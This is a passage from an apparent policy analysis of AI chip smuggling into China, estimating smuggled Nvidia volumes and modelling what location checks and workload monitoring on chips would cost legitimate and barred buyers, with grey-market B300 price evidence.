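The next figure is the detection rate, the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have uncovered. No one has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI used a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although a note to the same report gives the upper end as 60 per cent. Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), and argued that the rate should be higher than for some other smuggled goods because catching repeat offenders also reveals their earlier shipments.

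The result depends heavily on the assumed share of smuggling that investigators found. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived. The true total would then be 1.5 million if investigators had found 10 per cent of all smuggling, 600,000 if they had found 25 per cent, and fewer than 190,000 if they had found 80 per cent. The full simulation gives about 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

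The detection rate measures how often a diversion becomes known, perhaps years later, and the people who then face charges are mostly exporters and middlemen. It should therefore not be used as the chance of punishment in the expected penalty, *e*. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so *e* may be very small for the company that ends up with the chip.

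The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per seller ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the United States banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Some companies import chips without going through sellers a reporter could find, so Epoch AI assumed that sellers handled 82 per cent of the trade and scaled the total up. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

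Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long upper tail, and averaging draws from such distributions raises the median.

### Comparison with earlier estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was the first of the major estimates. It gives a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The report simulates two kinds of smuggler. One uses shell companies to buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. The other sets up a real cloud company in a third country, buys in bulk from manufacturers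 and re-exports part of the order. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers claimed to have around 100,000 H100s in total, though CNAS considered this data unreliable.

The table gives the medians in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
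| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103 (13–599) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140, taken from CNAS | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, each with less than a third of the computing power of an H100. ChinaTalk counted all 140,000 chips as H100s, which overstates the computing power if CNAS was right about the mix. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed a larger share of Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk did, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

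The estimates overlap comfortably, but they share sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took the number of sellers and their sales from CNAS too. All three relied on many of the same newspaper investigations. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public, so another indictment could easily change the estimates again.

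Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI reported in *Geopolitics of AI* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion bought as much computing power per dollar as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, although some of those servers may not have held restricted chips. Malaysia alone would then account for over a quarter of the median estimate, so totals near the bottom of the range look unlikely.

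### Barred buyers with ordinary aims

These estimates reveal little about who ends up with the chips, because the evidence comes mostly from exporters and sellers. The few buyers that reporters have identified include some ordinary businesses. One broker arranged a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for a Chinese electrical appliance manufacturer. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the servers had been installed. The manufacturer could have been buying for someone else, but its own business gives it no obvious reason to fear an inspection of what it computes.

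Chinese companies also spend heavily on hardware they can legally obtain. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. By ChinaTalk's figures, rented capacity, which most of the industry thought was lawful until November 2026, is more than twice as large as smuggled capacity. Companies that mainly wanted secrecy probably wouldn't spend so much openly.

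However, renting is weaker evidence of innocent aims than buying a permitted card, because a tenant can be hard to identify. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models home. They may have carried the data by hand because it was cheaper than sending it over a network, or to avoid attention.

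American regulators recognise that some barred buyers have harmless uses. The November rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", programs that rank or suggest products and content, if the data centre's supplier files an online report. This is already a small bargain, in which a Chinese retailer gets computing power in exchange for disclosure of its purpose.

Other barred buyers would probably object to monitoring even if they were given a licence. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, through intermediaries without the usual credentials. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. Such ties are common among Chinese universities and do not prove that a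 given chip was used for military work, but they make it much more likely that a check on use would expose something sensitive.

In the formula, a barred company with ordinary aims has *h* close to zero once it holds a licence, and its *R* is probably negative because a governed Nvidia chip would serve it better than the alternatives. A weapons laboratory has a large *h* with or without a licence. Nobody knows how the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents divide between these two kinds of buyer. C4ADS traced only 56 chips, too few to show the split when Epoch AI estimates that smugglers delivered 280,000 in 2025. An analyst therefore has to work through several values for the split.

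A company with innocent aims may also have something to hide if it has smuggled chips. If it accepts governed chips, inspectors or monitoring software may find the smuggled servers, and it could lose them. Its *h* then includes the value of its old chips, multiplied by the chance that the new arrangement exposes them. A promise not to pursue past purchases might bring *R* back down at little cost to the government, though it would also reward the smuggling.

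### China as the buyer behind the buyers

Persuading ByteDance to accept an offer may not be enough, because Beijing can block the import. The first major sign of this came in July 2025, just after the United States lifted its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, or hidden ways to track or control it from outside. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress for location tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation, and the regulator published no technical proof. Epoch AI notes that China later restricted imports of the H20.

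The H20 was a serious loss for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk reports that they had bought about 1.5 million of the chips by April 2025, and says the H20's fast memory arguably made it better than an H100 for running finished models, despite its much slower arithmetic.

Beijing may have objected because it feared surveillance, or because it wanted a reason to steer orders to Huawei. The motive affects which inducements could work. If Beijing feared surveillance, a location check that had no remote off-switch and was open to inspection by Chinese engineers could weaken its objection. But adding governance features to a chip could also make Beijing more likely to refuse it, a risk that no company would include in its own calculation. If the aim was to support domestic manufacturers, assurances about surveillance would change nothing.

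The dispute over the H200 supports the industrial explanation, at least in part. Washington began licensing the chip for China in January 2026, on conditions that included customer screening, and Beijing then held up the imports. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Nvidia had made about 250,000 more H200s by early March, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Chinese approval. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that more Chinese companies had American licences but that deliveries were still negligible. Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training models, reportedly fewer than 200,000 in total, and should give priority to Chinese processors for running them.

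The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The chips were to remain in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting clearance.

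An H200 has as much computing power as an H100 by the regulators' measure, so the chips stranded in Hong Kong had about as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

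Chinese companies would evidently have taken more. An eight-chip H200 server cost about three times as much on the mainland in October 2026 as it had a year earlier, and CNA's sources said small quantities had come in through intermediaries. Chinese chips remain a poor replacement for Nvidia's in training models. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, and only two had used Chinese chips. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's factories.

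Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips for reasons the companies do not share, including the growth of domestic manufacturers, protection against a future American ban and the fear of surveillance. In the model, let *d* be the amount, in dollars per chip, that the government would give up to have a company buy a Chinese chip instead of an American one. A licensed import goes ahead only if the inducement is at least *R* + *d*.

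Suppose, using invented figures, that *d* is $50,000. A company that wants H200s for training has an *R* of −$60,000, because Chinese chips are bad at training, and Beijing lets it import them. A company that wants to run finished models has an *R* of only −$20,000, and Beijing would refuse unless it were offered $30,000 per chip. This matches the policy that officials reportedly gave Alibaba and the others. It also shows why a better offer to the companies may achieve nothing. They would have bought the chips anyway, and extra support from Nvidia engineers has little appeal for a government that wants its companies to stop depending on Nvidia. The government would need to receive something it values, such as a concession in trade talks.

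For licensed imports, the analyst should use Beijing's valuation and treat all ten approved companies as covered by a single decision. For smuggled and rented chips, the company's own valuation is the better guide, because Beijing has not stopped its companies from obtaining computing power by those routes. A Chinese company could therefore be eager to accept governed H200s, unable to import them, and still looking to buy smuggled ones.

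### G42 and the United Arab Emirates

G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, accepted the kind of bargain that Beijing has resisted. In 2024 it agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations under an arrangement with the US government that gave it access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. G42 accepted limits on what it could do with its own data centres in exchange for better chips, though the condition concerned suppliers more than monitoring.

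The reward grew considerably in July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of close export-control partners. The department also allowed G42 and its cloud division, Core42, to buy advanced chips without a licence. It lifted the same requirement for eight American companies building in the UAE, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Amazon. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata 2026) described the UAE as the first Arab country to gain A:5 status. Other buyers there still need licences for the best chips.

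The privilege expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews its approval or the two firms become American companies. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that the demand to become American takes up 17 words of a rule of about 5,000, and that export-control experts had never seen a demand like it. The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves, and it could mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares.

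G42 is a national project, so Emirati leaders would make this choice. A private owner would compare the cost of restructuring with the profit from the chips, but these leaders would also lose a symbol of the country's standing in AI if the company became American. June Park, a political economist, said in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) that Abu Dhabi was more likely to keep the present arrangement than to restructure. The analyst should use the state's valuation here as well, but the term *d* differs in kind. The UAE has no domestic equipment maker like Huawei to protect, so giving up Chinese equipment did little harm to its industrial policy, but giving up ownership of G42 could be a great loss.

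The G42 bargain does not show what it would cost to get a buyer to accept monitoring, or even to drop Huawei, because chips were only one part of a much larger relationship. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the Commerce Department justified the July rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran during the war that began in February and its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. The same rule eased exports of military equipment, satellites and spacecraft. Dividing the total value by the number of chips would give a dollar figure per chip, but no other buyer could expect the same terms.

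### Governments that supervise without choosing

Malaysia lies between these cases. Its government does not pick chips for local companies, but it has begun to monitor the chips on Washington's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that the trade minister had formed a task force to tighten the rules. In November 2026 his ministry said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use. The US Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

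For a Malaysian cloud firm, the analyst should still use the firm's own valuation, with two corrections. If the firm already has to report its imports and power use to its own government, a location check adds less to its costs, so *c* is smaller. Inspectors who can compare a site's electricity bill with its declared chips are also more likely to notice missing chips, so *e* is larger for a firm that resells them. Both changes lower *R*. The Malaysian government might still want something in return, and an American offer made only to the firms would leave it with the cost of enforcement.

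## What monitoring costs a legitimate buyer

For a legitimate buyer, *h* is zero, so much depends on *c*, the ordinary cost of monitoring. It covers staff time and lost output, exposure of commercial secrets, the risk that a foreign government cuts the buyer off, new security holes, lost customers and a lower resale price. Most of these are small when a chip only proves its location, but some are far larger when it also reports what it computes.

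Several of the available measurements are percentages of a chip's output, so an analyst must first value that output. Suppose an operator rents out each chip at $2 an hour and finds customers for 70 per cent of the hours. A chip then earns about $12,300 a year, which is worth about $39,000 over four years at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Losing 1 per cent of that output costs about $390 per chip. An operator whose chips often stand idle loses less, because it can catch up in slack hours. A laboratory that trains models around the clock would have to buy or rent extra chips to make up the loss.

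### Staff time and lost output

For a location check, the chip only signs a short reply now and then, which takes almost none of its time. The operator's main costs are staff and interruptions. If an engineer on $200,000 a year spends half her time on the system, that is $20 per chip a year, and eight lost hours add $16. If operators also had to pay for the landmark servers, that would add $25 to $125 per chip a year. The total over four years is roughly $190 to $510. The staffing figures are guesses, but if they were three times too low, the total would still be under $750. A university with 100 chips would pay much more per chip.

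The cost of reporting workloads is harder to estimate because nobody sells a chip with a tamper-resistant meter. The nearest product is confidential computing, in which the processor and GPU encrypt data while they work on it and sign a statement identifying the software they have loaded. This lets a customer run a model on someone else's server without trusting the server's owner. A meter that an owner cannot falsify would need some of the same protection, so the slowdown from confidential computing is a rough guide to the slowdown from metering.

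*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run with confidential computing on and off, on the same server of eight B200s. With well-configured software, confidential computing reduced output by 1 to 3 per cent when running finished models and by 10 to 13 per cent when training on all eight chips. The losses came from encrypting traffic between the chips and between the chips and the server, while arithmetic inside each chip ran at the same speed. Each instruction from the server to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, so ordinary software that sends many small instructions lost 30 to 40 per cent of its output. Bundling the instructions removed most of that loss. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in the confidential computing business, and so have an interest in reporting a low figure.

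Results for the H100 are worse and less consistent. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found a loss below 7 per cent for most typical queries and almost none for larger models. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one H100 at Mozilla and found that the larger one lost more. Losses were 15 to 17 per cent of normal output (published as 18 to 21 per cent of the slower run's output), and they advise operators to reserve 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, found the highest losses when they kept swapping models in and out of the chip's memory. Output was 45 to 70 per cent higher without the protection, which means the protection reduced it by 31 to 41 per cent. Loading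 a model means encrypting all of it, so an operator who keeps one model in memory avoids most of that work.

A competent operator with new chips loses about $400 to $1,200 per chip when running models and $3,900 to $5,100 when training them. Both ranges could overstate the cost of metering, because a meter that adds up arithmetic operations and signs the total would not have to encrypt everything else. They could also be too low for very large training runs, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single server. They also did not time the start-up of the protected system or the checking of its signature. Some operators would choose confidential computing anyway because their customers want it, and for them the slowdown is not a cost of monitoring.

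### Commercial secrets and foreign control

A location check reveals roughly where a data centre is, which its customers often know already. A workload report could show a rival when a company was training a large model and how large it was. Suppose such a leak would cost the operator $10 million and monitoring adds a 1 per cent chance of it over the chips' life. The expected cost is $100,000, or $20 per chip for an operator with 5,000 chips. A company that sees its training methods as its main asset would put the loss far higher, and would have good reason to keep that estimate private.

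Prices for sovereign cloud services, which keep a customer's data and control over the service within the customer's own jurisdiction, give an outside measure of what monitoring costs a legitimate buyer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened a sovereign cloud for Europe in January 2026, based in Germany, staffed by EU residents and separate from its other data centres. According to Patience (2026), in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure*, AWS put the premium over its Frankfurt prices at 10 to 15 per cent, similar to what it charges for its government-approved cloud in the United States. A price comparison by the consultancy tecRacer, *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026), found a premium of 15 per cent on each of six services.

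A writer at european.cloud compared three services and found the sovereign version slightly cheaper than Frankfurt, but could not reconcile this with the 15 per cent premium. The writer may have compared euro prices with dollar prices without converting them. In tecRacer's table, a terabyte of storage costs €247.58 in the sovereign cloud and $250.88 in Frankfurt, and the ratio is the same for the other five services. Without conversion, the sovereign cloud would appear about 1 per cent cheaper. The premium also depends on the exchange rate. If Amazon kept its euro prices and the euro fell from $1.16 to $1.05, the premium would shrink from 15 per cent to about 4.

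On the assumed chip, 10 to 15 per cent of earnings is $3,900 to $5,800. This is a list price, so it shows only that the customers who pay it value the separation at least that much. Those who stay in Frankfurt may value it less, or may find moving too much trouble. The sovereign cloud had no GPUs when it opened, so none of these customers was paying to protect AI training. An American company still owns it, and Patience doubts that the strictest European regulators will accept it as fully sovereign. A customer who mainly feared American law might therefore pay more than 15 per cent for a service beyond that law's reach. Even so, $5,800 is a reasonable upper figure for a firm whose workload reports would go to a foreign authority. It is far too high for a location check, because nobody outside the firm sees its data.

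The expected cost of a cut-off needs a separate calculation that counts only the risk monitoring adds. The US government can already refuse a licence, or stop a manufacturer from supporting a foreign customer, even if the customer's chips report nothing. Monitoring without a remote off-switch gives a government evidence but no new way to cut a buyer off. If that evidence raised the annual chance of a cut-off by one in a thousand, the expected loss would be about $90 per chip. At one in a hundred, it would be about $900. A cautious firm would assign a higher cost than this average, because a cut-off would stop all of its chips at once.

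### Security holes, lost customers and resale

Any program or circuit that reports to an outsider gives attackers something new to attack. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that chipmakers rush to beat their rivals, which usually weakens security testing, and that buyers cannot easily judge the result. They also discuss deliberate flaws. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted some in two American encryption standards, and a suspicious government could fear the same of a monitoring chip. One of their remedies is to pass everything through two security processors, each made by a different bloc of countries. As an illustration, not a measurement, they suppose that this raises the expense from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. On a $30,000 chip the second processor would add $1,500,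 which belongs in the price *p_g* if the manufacturer passes it on.

The expected cost of a breach depends mostly on what an attacker could steal. If a workload meter adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a breach costing $20 million, the expected cost is about $13 per chip over four years. For a laboratory that could lose a model worth $1 billion, it is about $630 per chip. A location check is a smaller target, so a tenth of these amounts seems reasonable.

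Some customers may leave, even though monitoring would not stop anything they do. A chip earns about $1,000 a month, so if 5 per cent of tenants leave and the operator takes three months to replace them, it loses about $150 per chip. An operator that must report who its tenants are could lose many more of them. If 30 per cent left and the operator needed six months to replace them, it would lose about $1,800 per chip.

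Lower resale value matters only when the owner sells. Suppose a four-year-old chip would otherwise sell for $8,000, but buyers pay 10 per cent less because it comes with conditions. The owner loses $800 in four years' time, or about $550 in today's money, and a 20 per cent discount would cost about $1,100. Monitoring could also raise the resale price, since a signed record of where a chip has been would reassure second-hand buyers worried about smuggled goods.

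The table puts these ranges together for the operator with 5,000 chips.

| Dollars per chip over four years | Location check | Workload report |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, interruptions and landmark servers | 190–510 | 260–570 |
| Lost output | 0 | 0–5,100 |
| Commercial secrets | 0–20 | 20–5,800 |
| Foreign cut-off | 0–90 | 90–900 |
| Security holes | 0–60 | 10–630 |
| Customers who leave | 0–150 | 150–1,800 |
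| Lower resale price | 0–550 | 0–1,100 |
| Total | 190–1,380 | 530–15,900 |

The staff cost is higher for workload reports because it assumes a full-time engineer. The $15,900 figure is an extreme, since few operators would be at the top of every range at once and the upper figure for secrets already includes some of the fear of foreign control. The cloud firm in the earlier example valued the better support for governed chips at $5,000. At any cost in the first column, it would accept a location check without a reward. In the second column, its decision depends on whether it trains models and how much it trusts whoever reads the reports.

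### Evidence from car insurance

Most of these ranges rest on assumed probabilities. Economists can also infer the cost of monitoring from what people turn down to avoid it. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) does this for American motorists, using 50 million price quotes and the records of more than a million drivers insured by one large company in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a device into their cars for up to six months to record mileage, speed, hard braking and driving at night. In return they received an immediate discount, 4.6 per cent on average, and a further discount or surcharge at renewal that depended on how they had driven. The average monitored driver got 7 per cent off at renewal.

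Despite these discounts, only 10 to 20 per cent of drivers completed the monitoring. Jin and Vasserman modelled each driver's choice, working out what the device would probably have saved her in premiums and how much risk it involved. They then estimated how much drivers must also have disliked being monitored to explain why so many refused. The company had changed its discount over time and had not offered the device to everyone, which helped them to separate this dislike from other reasons for refusing. The average driver would have needed an expected gain of $93 to accept. In the 2019 draft, they put this at 12 per cent of the annual premium, with individual figures from $10 to $187.

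Riskier drivers disliked the device more, while older and better-educated drivers, and those with cleaner records, disliked it less. The people who accepted it were therefore already safer than average, and they also drove more carefully while it was in the car. Adjusted for the length of monitoring, their claims were about 30 per cent lower during monitoring than in the months after they unplugged the device. This change in behaviour accounted for 64 per cent of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and the rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, found that monitored customers in another American programme drove more safely in several respects but did not drive less.

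Like these motorists, a data-centre operator knows more about its own conduct than the monitor does, can refuse monitoring, and will dislike the device more if it has more to hide. The motorist's $93 combines two terms that the formula keeps separate. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) suggests that the figure may reflect worries about privacy or the effort of driving more carefully. The loss of privacy belongs in *c*, but the loss to someone who likes to speed and has to stop is closer to *h*.

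The two cases differ too much for the dollar figure to apply to chips. Twelve per cent of the assumed chip's earnings would be about $4,700, but nothing suggests that companies value privacy in the same proportion as motorists. The device stayed in the car for months, whereas a governed chip reports for years. A motorist could drop out during the first two months without a penalty, and one with a bad score paid a higher premium but could move to another insurer. An operator with a bad report might face an investigation or lose its supply of chips. On the other hand, a company can calculate its savings with a spreadsheet and may be less deterred by the effort of deciding.

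Jin and Vasserman calculated that the insurer would have earned the most by giving customers a 22.1 per cent discount for accepting the monitoring device, almost five times the discount it actually gave, and charging everyone else only 2.7 per cent more. A bigger surcharge would have driven customers to rival insurers. A chipmaker with strong competitors would face the same limit if it tried to make unmonitored chips expensive.

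### Objections and what firms have accepted

The American chip industry opposed compulsory location checks when Congress first considered them. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two trade associations, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act's "burdensome" tracking requirements. According to Transformer, they warned that the rules could cost too much without working, and asked for a technical review before any legislation. The bill gave manufacturers 180 days after enactment to comply, and critics said that big changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the key a location check needs. One estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was that manufacturers could deploy the feature in as little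 as six months.

Nvidia worried that foreign customers might buy elsewhere if they came to see its chips as instruments of American surveillance, and some critics of the bill feared that Huawei would gain. The cost of the check itself hardly matters to this argument, because a customer can reject a chip over a $200 feature if it believes that a more intrusive one will follow.

An honest buyer may want the check. O'Gara and colleagues note that it would let owners show cheaply that they still hold their chips and are complying with export controls. For a Malaysian cloud firm whose orders attract suspicion, that proof could be worth more than the $190 to $1,380 the check costs. The gain is part of the inducement *I* if the proof brings a faster licence, and part of *v_g* if it only reassures the firm's customers and lenders.

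Firms' behavior so far supports the reply, at least for location. Owners enrolled more than 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, apparently with no reward beyond the tool itself, which fits a *c* of a few hundred dollars. Nvidia's change of course weakens the claim that the checks are impractical. It may be less useful as evidence about lost customers, because the company was under pressure from Congress and may have accepted some losses to avoid a stricter law. Neoclouds have had only days to respond, so it is too early to tell how many will object.

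The evidence for the argument about trust comes more from governments than from firms. Beijing complained about backdoors, and private buyers have not reacted as strongly in public.

There is much less evidence on workload reports, since the owners of those 100,000 chips have not agreed to anything like metering. The closest case is the November 2026 rule's exemption for recommender systems, but it relies on the supplier's own declaration, which the chip does not verify.

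## What grey-market prices reveal about the value of unmonitored compute

A location check costs a legitimate buyer a few hundred dollars per chip. It is much harder to observe how much other buyers would pay to avoid one, because they have good reason to keep quiet. The closest thing to a published price for unmonitored compute is the price of smuggled Nvidia chips in China. The grey-market premium is the price of a chip sold outside authorised channels minus its authorised price elsewhere. In late November 2026 the premium on Nvidia's B300 was about $300,000 per chip, more than four times the chip's US price. Most of that premium is what buyers pay to get a good chip at all, so it greatly overstates the value of escaping monitoring.

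### The price of a B300 server

The B300 is the strongest chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and exporters have never been allowed to ship it to China without a licence. Server makers install eight in each server, so press reports give prices per server. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that a server cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million in April 2026 (*Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*). In *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, Tom's Hardware reported that the *Financial Times* had found prices above 8 million yuan by June.

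Three resellers told the *South China Morning Post* that the price held at about 22 million yuan for several weeks in November, up from about 15 million a few months earlier. Those figures come from a commentary by the financial blog ZeroHedge, reposted on the website Freedom Bunker. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that a *Washington Post* reporter who asked around Shenzhen's electronics market heard prices of $3 million to $3.4 million.

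The table sets each price beside the American price in the same report.

| Date | Price of an eight-chip server in China | Reported by | US price in the same report | Premium per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $575,000) | Reuters | $500,000 | $9,000 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | Reuters | $550,000 | $59,000 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | *Financial Times* | Nearly $400,000 | $88,000 |
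| Late November 2026 | 22 million yuan (about $3 million) | *South China Morning Post* | $770,000 to $1.2 million | $225,000 to $279,000 |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | *Washington Post* | $500,000 to $600,000 | $300,000 to $363,000 |

The *South China Morning Post* rounded its dollar figure down. World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*, a Chinese-language report, put 23 million yuan at about $3.4 million. At that rate, 22 million yuan is $3.25 million, which would raise the premium per chip by about $31,000.

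Most of the rise came before the November rule on remote access. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price at $2.8 million on 9 November, at least a week before the rule. Traders may have expected the rule, and Nvidia was already limiting its partners' Chinese clients.

The American prices differ by a factor of three, partly because the sources priced different things. The *Financial Times* priced the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand machine. Reuters asked people in the industry what a B300 server cost. The *South China Morning Post* used public listings, which varied by manufacturer. Large customers usually negotiate, so listings probably overstate what they pay. The servers can also differ in memory, storage, networking and support. The date of each price matters too, because Reuters recorded a 10 per cent rise in the American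 price in a few months, and a worldwide shortage of memory chips was making all such hardware more expensive. The calculations below use $550,000 per server, or about $69,000 per chip, unless otherwise stated. At that price, the premium in late November was about $306,000.

### Quotations and completed sales

Only some of these prices come from actual server sales. According to the TechSpot article *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, Reuters relied on four industry sources and the *Financial Times* on interviews with Chinese chip traders. Traders know what they last paid, but they also benefit when customers expect prices to rise.

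The November figures are weaker evidence. The *Washington Post* collected price quotes, and World Journal adds that sellers wanted a deposit before showing the reporter the chips. The *New York Post* found similar offers in videos on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. The paper could not verify them, and people in the trade warned that many of the sellers were middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times. World Journal also describes a broker who flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen after hearing that someone there had B300s to sell. He found 40 or 50 people waiting in the lobby, all of them middlemen too. When dozens of brokers advertise the same few machines, nobody may have paid the quoted price. One Shenzhen reseller told the *South China Morning Post* that B300 servers had long been out of stock.

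Contracts, court cases and loan documents give better evidence, but they mostly concern earlier months. A July 2025 *Financial Times* investigation, based partly on sales contracts and company filings, found that servers with eight B200s, the B300's predecessor, sold for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reports that this was about 50 per cent above the American price and that sellers could make more than $100,000 on each machine. The premium was therefore about $17,500 to $20,400 per chip.

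Taiwanese prosecutors allege that one group made about $21 million by shipping 74 B300 servers to China, or about $284,000 per server and $35,500 per chip. The group shipped them before the first arrests in the summer of 2026, when the reported premium was between $9,000 and $88,000. The alleged profit per chip lies within that range, so the prices that traders gave Reuters and the *Financial Times* look roughly right.

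The best evidence of autumn prices is a loan. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that a Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips to a local bank and borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million), or $194,000 per chip. (Alice Huang is a former executive of Megaspeed.) Banks rarely lend more than they think the collateral would fetch, so the bank presumably valued the rack at least that highly, unless the company also pledged other assets. The rack's value also includes processors and fast links that an ordinary eight-chip server lacks. The loan is consistent with a price well above the American one, but it cannot confirm $375,000 per chip.

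Bloomberg also obtained documents showing that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had signed a contract to rent 32 B300 servers inside China (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, a leading developer was renting smuggled hardware for ordinary commercial work, which suggests that demand does not come only from people with something to hide.

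### Why a barred buyer's premium measures access

The value of being unmonitored is the extra amount a buyer would pay for an unmonitored chip over the same chip with monitoring. A buyer in China cannot choose between the two, because nobody is allowed to sell it a monitored B300. It can choose only a smuggled B300, a worse chip, or no chip.

Suppose a Chinese video company could earn $400,000 from a B300 over the chip's life, after paying for electricity and staff, and that a Huawei chip would leave it $50,000 better off after it had paid for the chip. The company would pay up to $350,000 for a smuggled B300, even though monitoring would stop none of its work. If Washington allowed Nvidia to sell it a governed B300 for $69,000, it would buy that one instead. The $350,000 therefore measures the value of access to the chip, and the company's *h* is zero.

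A Shenzhen seller told the *Washington Post* that he had customers from Russia and Iran. Those countries are also under embargo, so these customers would pay a premium for any good chip, whatever they planned to do with it.

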